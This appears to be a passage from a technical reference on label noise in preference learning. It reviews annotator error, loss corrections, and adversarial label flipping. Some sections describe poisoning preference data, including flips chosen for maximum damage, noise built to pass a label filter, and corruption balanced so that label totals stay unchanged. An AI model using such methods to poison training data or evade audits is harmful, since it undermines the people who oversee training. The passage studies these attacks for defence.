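Adding the penalty brought the score down to 0.118, but this looks more like damage control than recovery. The attacker's target was 40.3 units from the clean solution, measured by the model's weights, and the starting model lay exactly halfway between them. A model that had never trained would thus be about 20.2 units from the clean solution. Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 units away, and ordinary training 30.7. (The halfway calculation is this reference's own.)

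In smaller tests on three datasets, with 6,000 pairs each, trimming without the penalty never beat ordinary training against targeted flips at budgets from 5% to 30%. The penalised defences helped at 20% and 30%, mostly because of the penalty. On the Reddit data at 30%, the divergence fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the penalty alone and to 0.039 with both the penalty and trimming. At 5%, the penalised defences did more harm than the attack. On the Reddit data, they gave a divergence of 0.030, while ordinary training gave 0.015.

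The theory also doesn't cover real chatbots. Training a whole neural network changes its features, and therefore the effect of flipping a label, so a ranking of pairs calculated at the start can become outdated.

### Noise designed to pass a filter

An attack can also fail to be the worst case it was meant to be. In their study of simulated robots, Li and colleagues included noise designed to get past RIME, the learner that filters out implausible labels. This noise uses the true labels to find pairs for which the wrong answer looks most plausible to the current reward model. On the Walker robot, it turned out to be easier than uniform noise at all four error rates:

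| Robot and noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, designed | 898 | 822 | 550 | 217 |
| HalfCheetah, uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, designed | 565 | 531 | 408 | 26 |
| Quadruped, uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Quadruped, designed | 508 | 432 | 85 | 79 |

The figures are average returns over five runs. None of the Walker differences is conclusive on its own, since none exceeds about 2.2 standard errors, but all four are in the same direction. On the other two robots, the designed noise was harder to learn from in seven of eight cases, and on HalfCheetah at 40% noise it almost stopped the robot from learning.

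One possible explanation is that evading the filter limits the harm. A wrong label passes if the reward model already gives it a substantial probability, and such a label changes the model less than one that contradicts a confident prediction. The noise was designed to defeat the filter, so it may not be the noise that does the most harm to the robot. Similarly, in the third column of the previous table, flipping the pairs with the largest individual effects did about half as much damage as flipping pairs whose effects added up in one direction. A test against any particular attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the possible harm.

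### What label totals can't reveal

A swap always preserves the marginal label distribution. An adversary with a budget can also preserve it by changing equal numbers of labels in each direction. In the ten comparisons above, suppose the judge saw X first in one of the two decisive pairs and second in the other, so the clean labels are "first" and "second". Flipping both labels is equivalent to swapping them, which changes the ranking of the robots but not the total for each label.

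To keep the totals of pass-or-fail labels unchanged, an adversary must balance each undeserved pass with an undeserved fail, so balancing uses at most half of the labels they can corrupt. With ratings or returns, any reordering of the labels keeps the histogram unchanged. If a dataset stores the chosen answer in one column and the rejected answer in another, there are no totals to check.

Checking the total number of passes can therefore detect corruption only if it changes more labels in one direction than the other, and small imbalances can still go unnoticed. If 10% of robot landings are good, the number of passes in uncorrupted batches of 1,000 typically varies by 9 or 10. Checking for contradictions can also miss corruption. If the true order of five items is A, B, C, D, E, flipping the labels that compare C with A and B produces the consistent order C, A, B, D, E.

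Comparing totals within groups, such as each robot, annotator or topic, reveals more, unless the adversary has balanced those too. Relabelling a random sample avoids this problem if nobody can predict which records it will contain. If 5% of the labels are corrupt, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are corrupt, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Telling a corrupted label from an honest mistake is harder, because honest mistakes may be much more common.

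### Using the worst case for honest errors

A guarantee against a budget of corrupted labels is useful even when nobody is malicious. Honest errors can cluster in ways that researchers don't know about, perhaps on one topic or among long answers. The guarantee covers these errors whatever their pattern, as long as there are few enough of them, whereas a guarantee for random flips does not. Mandal and colleagues count an ordinary Bradley–Terry mistake on a close pair as clean data, so only other errors use up the budget.

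"Few enough" is a strict condition, though. In the earlier example, annotators reverse every label on one topic, so no correct evidence about that topic remains. The coverage condition then fails, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem is more useful when, for example, errors on the topic affect 1% of the dataset and the other labels on the topic are correct.

The bounds are also far too loose for a developer to work out how many bad labels are acceptable. Under full coverage, the complete bound contains a factor of exp(2L), where L is the largest possible size of a trajectory's feature vector. The paper's scaling allows L to reach 10 for a trajectory of 100 steps, which makes this factor about 485 million. Even if the bound's unspecified constant is 1, the bound is below an agent's greatest possible loss only if fewer than one record in 50 million is corrupt, so a dataset of 160,000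 comparisons could not contain even one corrupt record.

The growth rates are more informative than the totals. They imply that a developer worried about unknown errors may gain more from collecting comparisons on questions that have few of them than from removing a few more bad labels. In the ten comparisons, for example, replacing four of the eight same-robot pairs with pairs of X and Y would give six decisive labels. If X won all six, two flips could no longer reverse the ranking.

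## How noisy is real human feedback, and which model fits it?

A guarantee that holds for a limited number of errors is useful only to someone who knows roughly how many errors the labels contain. A common figure for public preference datasets is 20% to 40%, which Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, repeat from earlier studies. Most such figures count more than mistakes, and some depend on a model that learned from the labels it was judging. (The derivations and worked numbers in this section are this reference's own, except where a source is named.)

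### Slips, disagreements and made-up answers

An annotator who knows which answer is better can still press the wrong button or skip a paragraph. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that repeated the user's message. The same annotator scored this reply 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another, probably without reading it properly the second time. Noise models describe such slips well because a clean label exists and the annotator failed to give it.

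Two careful annotators can also want different things, like the users who disagreed about cats and dogs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the choice between a detailed answer and a short one as another case with no single correct preference.

People sometimes have no preference until someone asks for one. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In one chatbot dataset, a user wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and one annotator rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The annotator probably had no opinion to report, so it is hard to say which rating is the error.

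Some cases fall in between. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which impression came first. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference and think it carries some information about the annotator's values.

Asking the same person twice helps tell these cases apart. People with different tastes should each repeat their own answer, while slips and made-up answers tend to change. But repetition can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even if the researchers wanted to measure emotional support.

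### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many studies report how often annotators agree, which is easier to measure than how often they are right. Suppose two judges compare the same pairs of clips, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right on 64% of the pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. In general, if both judges have flip rate ε, their agreement rate A satisfies

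$$A=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A-1=(1-2\varepsilon)^2.$$

This is the factor 1 − 2ε from random flipping, squared because both judges make errors.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, the judges might never err on some pairs and guess on the rest. They would disagree on half of the guessed pairs, and each judge would be wrong on half of them, so the error rate would equal the disagreement rate.

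| Agreement | Error rate if all pairs are equally hard | Error rate if judges guess on some pairs and never err on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 24.5% | 37% |
| 68% | 20% | 32% |
| 72.6% | 16.4% | 27.4% |

If two judges are equally good, err independently on each pair, and never do worse than guessing, the true rate lies between the values in the two columns. An agreement rate alone can't narrow that range further.

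The top and bottom rows use published figures. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and that the labelers who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The Anthropic figure compares two different groups, who may not be equally accurate. If the researchers were right on 90% of pairs, and all pairs were equally hard, the crowdworkers would be right on only 66%.

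Shared biases make the error rate estimated from agreement too low. Two judges who always choose the longer answer agree on every pair, but if the longer answer is better only 60% of the time, each is wrong on 40% of pairs. Differences in taste can make the estimate too high. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% the other, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 30% even though nobody made a mistake.

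### Estimates of wrong labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR

Wang and colleagues tried to find the wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of chatbot comparisons (HH in earlier sections). They trained ten reward models on it, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the models' reward gaps (chosen answer minus rejected answer) for each pair. For about 25% of the pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the rejected answer had the higher mean reward even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

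To check whether these labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set, sorted by the same average gap. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. This is good evidence that many labels on the lowest-gap pairs are wrong, but not that every label with a negative gap is. GPT-4 and the reward models may also share some biases.

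A reward model's verdicts on its own training data can mislead in both directions. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong and the reward models are wrong on a share m of the pairs, independently. They will then disagree with the labels on a share

$$\varepsilon(1-m)+m(1-\varepsilon).$$

The labels and the reward models would disagree on about 25% of pairs if 20% of the labels were wrong and the models erred on about 8% of pairs, but also if 10% of the labels were wrong and the models erred on about 19%. The true label error rate could also exceed 25%. If the annotators often preferred long answers for no good reason, the reward models will have learned to do so too, and those errors won't produce any disagreement.

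Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Models trained on the fifth of pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping those labels improved the models. The researchers take this to confirm that the labels were wrong. But correct labels could give the same result if they were exceptions to a general pattern. Suppose longer answers are usually better. The pairs the reward models get "wrong" will then include many in which the shorter answer really is better, and a model trained only on those pairs will learn to prefer shorter answers everywhere.

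In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used the new set of labels as the ground truth for their experiments. As a check, they trained chatbots directly on the original labels and on the new set, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each chatbot with the starting model.

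| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| After flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts in each dataset, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The improvement on HH-RLHF is well beyond sampling error, but the one on TL;DR is not. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. If so, more than half of the flipped labels were wrong, which only implies error rates above 12.5% in HH-RLHF and 10% in TL;DR, a much weaker claim than 25% and 20%.

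Even the weaker claims hold only if the win rates improved because the labels became more accurate. But the flips also stopped the labels from contradicting each other, since every label now matches the ranking of a single reward model. A chatbot may learn more from consistent labels even if half of the flips were mistakes.

Wang and colleagues wrote only that the pairs with negative gaps "may have incorrect preference labels", but Zhang and colleagues cite them as saying that approximately 20% to 30% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment supports a slightly different claim. They sorted pairs by how hard they were to fit during training, then trained reward models on different halves of the data. On helpfulness prompts, a chatbot trained with the easiest half won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, whereas one trained with the full dataset won 32.0%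 and lost 25.0%. The discarded pairs evidently did more harm than good, but besides mislabeled pairs they included many whose two responses people found hard to tell apart.

### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often individual annotators were inconsistent, using two datasets of ratings on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rate chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers counted two ratings of similar items by the same person as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By that standard, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

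These percentages overstate how often people changed their minds. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies, and only 44 of those also came from the same chatbot model. For the others, the annotator may have had a reason to give a different rating. The researchers sorted the 44 strict cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 points |
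| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 points |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the reply | 4 | 31.0 points |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 points |

If the sorting is right, slips explain only a small share of the cases. However, the sorting relied partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange, so they were almost certain to class greetings as non-attitudes. The researchers also selected only ratings that differed by 15 points or more, so the 44 cases don't show how often a repeated rating changes.

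PluriHarms allows a cleaner test, because three of its seven pairs of similar prompts make the same request in different words. Among 281 pairs of ratings for these prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. The two most affected pairs behaved very differently on average:

| Request | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
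| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

For the app, people moved in both directions and the changes almost cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor, the wording shifted the average by 15 points. A noise model that matched only the share of large changes would treat the two cases as nearly the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise.

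In this test, "inconsistency" instead means the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected if the prompts were a random selection from everything that person rated. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt 100 counts as very consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from dangerous ones counts as less consistent and will also have a lower average. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the measure itself.

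The 18.6% figure also needs careful interpretation. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the 18.6% combines these counts, the test covered about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on about 11% of them. Some verdicts would change with any smaller pool, so drawing from random halves would be a useful control. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

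Screening out careless people in advance would probably not solve the problem. In the PluriHarms data, demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent a person was. In the study's statistical model, the theme accounts for about half of the variance and the annotator for only about a tenth, which suggests that the subject of the question matters more than the annotator.

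### Human errors and synthetic errors

The clearest comparison of human and synthetic errors comes from image labelling. In 2021, Wei and colleagues collected labels from three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, whose correct labels were already known. Between 17% and 18% of the workers' labels were wrong, and taking a majority vote for each image reduced the error rate to 9%.

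Errors clustered on some images. All three workers were right on 59.8% of the images, compared with the 55.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Hard classes could explain part of this clustering, so the researchers grouped similar images within each class and tested whether the pattern of errors still varied between groups. It did, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

Wei and colleagues then made synthetic labels with the same transition matrix as the human ones and trained image classifiers on each set. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the classifiers were with human labels than with synthetic ones. The ELR method discourages networks from memorising wrong labels, and Co-teaching+ uses two networks that select training examples for each other.

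| Method | Majority vote (9% wrong) | Single labels (17% wrong) | A wrong label wherever a worker gave one (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.4 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Co-teaching+ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| ELR | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Most methods did worse with human errors than with synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that this is because people mislabel misleading images, and a network memorises those wrong labels more easily. But ELR did slightly better with human errors, so a test with synthetic errors could exaggerate one method's robustness and understate another's. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the differences were small (1.2 points for standard training).

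In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) made the corresponding comparison for preference learning by training simulated robots with labels from human teachers and from an oracle. Their own method and one of two older methods gave similar results with either kind of label. The second older method used the same kind of reward model as the first but a different algorithm for training the robot, and it did much worse with the oracle's labels. They conclude that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable.

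A noise model that adds errors to the oracle's labels can't easily explain this result, because the error-free labels were worse. The human teachers had a list of desirable behaviours, such as keeping a hopping robot balanced, so some of their "errors" may have been useful advice. Instructions seem to have helped in the same way in Christiano and colleagues' experiment, where labellers preferred a robot that stood upright. The comparison is rough, though, because with human labels one older method's scores had a standard deviation of 40 points between runs on one task, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

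### Small models and hurried people as supervisors

Researchers can also study realistic errors by using judges who find the task hard. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, did this with small language models and with people working under time limits. In most of their experiments, a small model supervised a larger one on mathematics problems, database queries or requests, some of them unsafe. The small model first wrote example answers for the larger one to imitate. A second version of the small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the larger model trained on these choices with DPO, which learns directly from preferences.

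Imitation made the larger models better than their small supervisors on every task, although not as good as models that imitated correct answers. DPO then improved the larger models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. When the researchers repeated the DPO stage on the mathematics problems with an oracle as the judge, the same imperfect model improved, so the unreliable choices were at least partly responsible for the earlier results.

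Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a trade-off in setting the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and when it was strong, the model stayed too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from the example answers.

The researchers' alternative repairs the set of examples by replacing an original example with the model's answer when the judge prefers that answer. A fresh model then trains on the revised set. This method beat DPO on all three kinds of task. It also beat DPO when people with limited time wrote the examples and made the comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model.

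These results look much worse for DPO than those from the experiments with random flips, where reversing 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by only about five points. Ye and colleagues describe their supervisors' errors as systematic, caused by failures of reasoning or social biases, so they don't average out as random flips do. The comparison is loose, because the starting models and tasks differ. A direct test would be to replace the small judge's errors with the same number of random flips and check whether DPO recovers.

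### How well each noise model fits

Uniform flipping describes slips, such as a wrong button press, reasonably well. It doesn't fit the rest of the evidence well, because the errors are unevenly spread. Workers' errors clustered on particular images, and agreement between GPT-4 and the HH-RLHF labels fell to almost 50% where the reward models gave the answers similar scores.

β-rational choice, in which errors become more likely as the reward gap shrinks, explains the close pairs much better. But it makes errors on obvious pairs extremely rare, and people do sometimes give a chatbot that only repeats their message a high score. Adding a small constant flip rate, as Christiano and colleagues did, allows for that. Even the combined model can't represent the reactor prompts, where a change of wording moved people's ratings mostly in one direction.

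Random swapping preserves the number of times each label occurs, but human errors can change it. In Wei and colleagues' labels for CIFAR-100, "man" appeared at least 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times, although each class has exactly 500 images. Some of the extra "man" labels were for images of a man holding a fish, where the official label was the fish, so those labels weren't exactly wrong. Other confusions were more balanced. About 20% of the images of snakes and worms received the other class's label, which swaps restricted to similar classes could imitate.

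For ratings, the evidence is less direct, because checking whether errors preserve the whole distribution requires clean ratings. The reactor prompts are still evidence against random swaps, which would give two prompts that deserve the same rating the same expected rating. The observed averages for the reactor prompts were 15 points apart.

Swapping fits made-up answers well. An annotator without an opinion may choose a number from their usual range, and exchanging ratings among one person's items has much the same effect. However, a swapped rating replaces a clean one that a learner could try to recover, and the greeting that received 10, 50 and 100 may have no clean rating.

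Item-dependent noise fits the evidence best, partly because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. The useful question is what the errors depend on. Most simulations make them depend on difficulty alone, so that people err more on close pairs but still choose the better answer more often than not. A systematic bias can break that rule. Suppose annotators respond to length as well as quality, so that

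$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(R_A-R_B+b\,(L_A-L_B)\big),$$

where L is an answer's length in hundreds of words and b is the strength of the bias. With b = 0.2, an answer with a reward of 1.5 that is 300 words longer will beat one with a reward of 2 slightly more than half the time. Unlike random flips, these errors don't compress the reward gaps or make them contradict each other. The labels fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but with reward R + bL instead of R.

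## How do learners correct for label noise, and what does each correction assume?

Biased labels can look exactly like clean labels for a different reward, so every correction needs an assumption from outside the data. Some methods need to know the flip rate. Others need only that errors are rarer than correct labels, or rely on the current model to notice them. (The derivations and worked numbers in this section are this reference's own, except where a source is named.)

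### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Suppose each preference label flips with probability ε. Let L(w,l) be the loss on a pair with the label as recorded, and L(l,w) the loss with the label reversed. The aim is a corrected loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the clean label. Call the corrected loss a when the recorded label is clean and b when it is flipped. If A is the loss on the clean label and B the loss on its reverse, then a and b must satisfy

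$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon\, b = A, \qquad \varepsilon\, a+(1-\varepsilon)\,b = B.$$

The second equation covers the case in which the other answer is the better one. Solving for a gives the corrected loss for any recorded label:

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l)-\varepsilon\, L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this loss to train chatbots directly on preferences. The loss adapts a correction that Natarajan and colleagues published for classifiers in 2013.

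Label smoothing, an older correction, adds the two weighted losses without dividing the sum: (1 − ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w). The table compares the two corrections at ε = 0.1 for a pair on which the model correctly predicts a reward gap of 1.

| Loss | Recorded label clean | Recorded label flipped | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.413 |
| Unbiased | 0.188 | 1.438 | 0.313 |
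| Smoothed | 0.413 | 1.213 | 0.493 |

The unbiased loss averages 0.313, exactly the ordinary loss on a clean label. Smoothing moves the average further from that value. It computes the expected loss after flipping each recorded label again with probability ε, so it compresses the reward gaps a second time. At ε = 0.1, a true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.83 under ordinary training and to 1.32 with smoothing. But smoothing also limits confidence. At ε = 0.1 it penalises any gap above 2.2, which makes it harder for a large network to memorise individual wrong labels.

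The unbiased loss has the opposite weakness, because it rewards larger predicted gaps without limit. Reversing a label always adds the predicted gap to the loss, so the unbiased loss equals the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times that gap. Correct and flipped labels on the same pair offset this effect on average, but most pairs in a chatbot dataset have only one label, and the correction makes training push harder on that label whether it is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean data, which is 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

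### What a wrong guess does

The correction needs ε, which nobody knows for human labels. If the true flip rate is 10% and the learner assumes another value, the fitted gaps are:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 2.22 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 15% | 1.18 | No limit |
| 20% | 1.44 | No limit |

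Underestimating the flip rate leaves some of the compression in place, but overestimating it can do much more harm. If a learner assumes 20% flips, its predicted win rates can't exceed 80%. When an answer wins more often than that, the loss keeps falling as the estimated gap grows. In this example, that happens for every pair whose true gap exceeds 1.95. Early stopping or a penalty for drifting from the starting model would limit the damage, but guessing low is safer.

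Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by validation. On HH, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. The validation labels contain errors too, but random flips lower every model's measured accuracy by the same rule, so they don't change the models' ranking. However, accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so the best ε isn't an estimate of how many labels in HH are wrong.

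### Tests of the unbiased loss

In the main test, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the clean preferences and the final score. Chowdhury and colleagues dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 pairs. They trained one set of models directly on the preferences and another through a separate reward model.

| Training | Direct | Through a reward model |
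|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothed, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss did best in both columns, while smoothing hurt in one and helped in the other. The conditions suited the correction because the flips were random, the learner knew their rate, and the data no longer included close pairs. On HH without added flips, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved its win rate over the starting model by 51% with the unbiased loss, 46% with the ordinary loss and 39% with smoothing.

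The correction is a poor choice for errors that aren't random, as Yang and colleagues' test with chosen flips showed.

### Unequal error rates

Pass-or-fail verdicts often have two different error rates. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extend the correction to any transition matrix T and give two versions of it.

The "backward" version multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. The landing judge from earlier sections fails 10% of good landings and passes 20% of bad ones. For this judge, the corrected loss is

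$$\frac{0.8\,\ell_{\text{pass}}-0.1\,\ell_{\text{fail}}}{0.7}\ \text{ on an observed pass,}\qquad \frac{0.9\,\ell_{\text{fail}}-0.2\,\ell_{\text{pass}}}{0.7}\ \text{ on an observed fail.}$$

The correction divides by J, Youden's index, so it increasingly amplifies random variation in the data as J approaches zero. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix in such cases, which amounts to assuming less noise.

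The "forward" version leaves the loss function unchanged and adds the noise to the model's predictions. If the model assigns probability p to a landing being good, it predicts an observed pass with probability 0.2 + 0.7p, and the loss compares that with the label. Christiano and colleagues did the same in 2017 when they assumed that 10% of answers were random. The average forward loss differs from the clean loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues count as a bias. Patrini and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model still minimises the forward loss at the correct probabilities. In their experiments on images and film reviews, the forward version generally beat the backward one.

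Both versions need T. To estimate it, Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels, then find the item that the network most confidently places in each class. The network's predictions for these items, called anchor points, become the rows of T. This method fails if no item's clean label is certain, or if error rates vary between items. In their experiments, small errors in T did only mild harm, but estimating T remained the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

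The same method would work for swapped verdicts. Both error rates depend only on q and the base rate π, which the learner can estimate from the swapped data. In the earlier example with 10% good landings and q = 0.4, the forward correction converts an observed pass probability of 0.46 back to (0.46 − 0.04)/0.6 = 0.7.

### Losses that work without the flip rate

A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), where z is the predicted gap in favour of the recorded choice. At z = 1 it is 0.269, with the label reversed it is 0.731, and the sum is always 1. Under random flips, the average of any symmetric loss ℓ is

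$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,(K-\ell(z)) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K.$$

Flipping labels at random rescales the expected loss and adds a constant, so the reward function with the lowest expected loss on clean labels also has the lowest expected loss on noisy ones. This holds for any flip rate ε below one half, so training doesn't require an estimate of ε.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply this to preferences and argue that it also covers unequal error rates. Suppose a dataset always lists GPT-4's answer first and GPT-3's second, and the annotator favours GPT-4, so "second" turns into "first" more often than the reverse. A reward model scores a pair by the difference between two rewards, so reversing both the order of the answers and the label leaves the loss unchanged. We can therefore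 treat the data as if the order had been shuffled at random. After shuffling, both labels are equally common and have the same flip rate. In an example from the 2025 preprint, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, 80% of clean labels are "first". None of these flip, but half of the "second" labels do, so the overall flip rate is 10%.

The argument works for an annotator who favours whichever answer comes first, provided the order is unrelated to the content, but it doesn't fully work for one who favours GPT-4. Shuffling makes the two error rates equal across the dataset, but the chance of an error on a given pair still depends on which answer is GPT-4's. Suppose careful judges would prefer GPT-3's answer to some prompt 70% of the time, and the annotator turns 40% of those choices into wins for GPT-4. GPT-4's answer then wins 30% + 28% = 58% of the time,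 and a model trained on these labels ranks it higher. Both error rates, 0 and 40%, are within the range the theorem allows. If careful judges always agreed on each pair, error rates below one half could not reverse the majority.

### What rank preservation guarantees

A learned reward is "rank-preserving" if it puts every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward R. Nishimori and colleagues prove that this guarantees policy improvement, meaning that the trained chatbot has a higher average true reward than the starting model. Training with the usual penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight W that grows with its learned reward. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance of R and W under the starting model, which is positive because a rank-preserving reward gives better answers larger weights.

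The guarantee is only that the chatbot improves. For example, three equally likely answers might have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 but learned rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1. The learned rewards rank the answers correctly, and training on them with a penalty strength of 1 raises the average true reward from 3.7 to 4.9. Training on the true rewards would raise it to almost 10.

Symmetric losses are prone to this kind of distortion because they cannot recover the size of the gap between two answers' scores. With unlimited data, the sigmoid loss pushes that gap towards infinity whether an answer wins 55% or 95% of the time. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and errors that don't depend on the items.

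The preprint tests the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 68.8% for the sigmoid loss and 58.3% for the ordinary logistic loss. The preprint also compares several losses in the chatbot experiment on HH and UFB described earlier, which used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These losses include the ramp loss, which is also symmetric, and a mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses from *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

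| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% | UFB, no flips | UFB, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Smoothed | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Unbiased, true rate given | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO mixture | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

At a 40% flip rate, the sigmoid loss gained 2.5 points over ordinary training on HH and 5.2 on UFB. Roughly half of each gain appeared without added flips, perhaps because the original labels contain errors. All the added flips were random and equally likely in both directions, so the experiments don't test the claim about unequal rates.

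The unbiased loss was no better than ordinary training here, even with the true flip rate, which seems to contradict the film-review result. One reason may be that the preprint's appendix prints the unbiased loss with a plus sign instead of a minus, which turns it into a multiple of the smoothed loss. If the code has the same error, the experiment never tested the unbiased loss. However, both this error and another in the smoothing formula may be only in the text. Without noise, the printed smoothing formula would train the model on reversed labels, and the 84.3% in the table rules that out.

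### Learning a flip probability for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2026) uses the forward correction but replaces the single flip rate with a separate probability for each pair. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p, and the estimated flip probability for pair x is $\varepsilon_x$, the loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x(1-p)\big].$$

A small logistic model estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the chatbot, and their implicit rewards under the chatbot. For each property, the model uses the average of the two answers' values and the size of the difference between them.

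The estimated flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ determines how strongly a label affects training. If the model assigns a recorded preference a probability of 5%, ordinary training gives the label a weight of 0.95. With $\varepsilon_x = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.27. At $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ the label has no effect, and above 0.5 training pushes the model towards the opposite preference.

The inputs include how much the answers differ in length but not which one is longer, so the estimated flip probability is the same whichever answer is better. Annotators who favour long answers make mistakes mainly when the shorter answer is better, and this noise model can't represent that.

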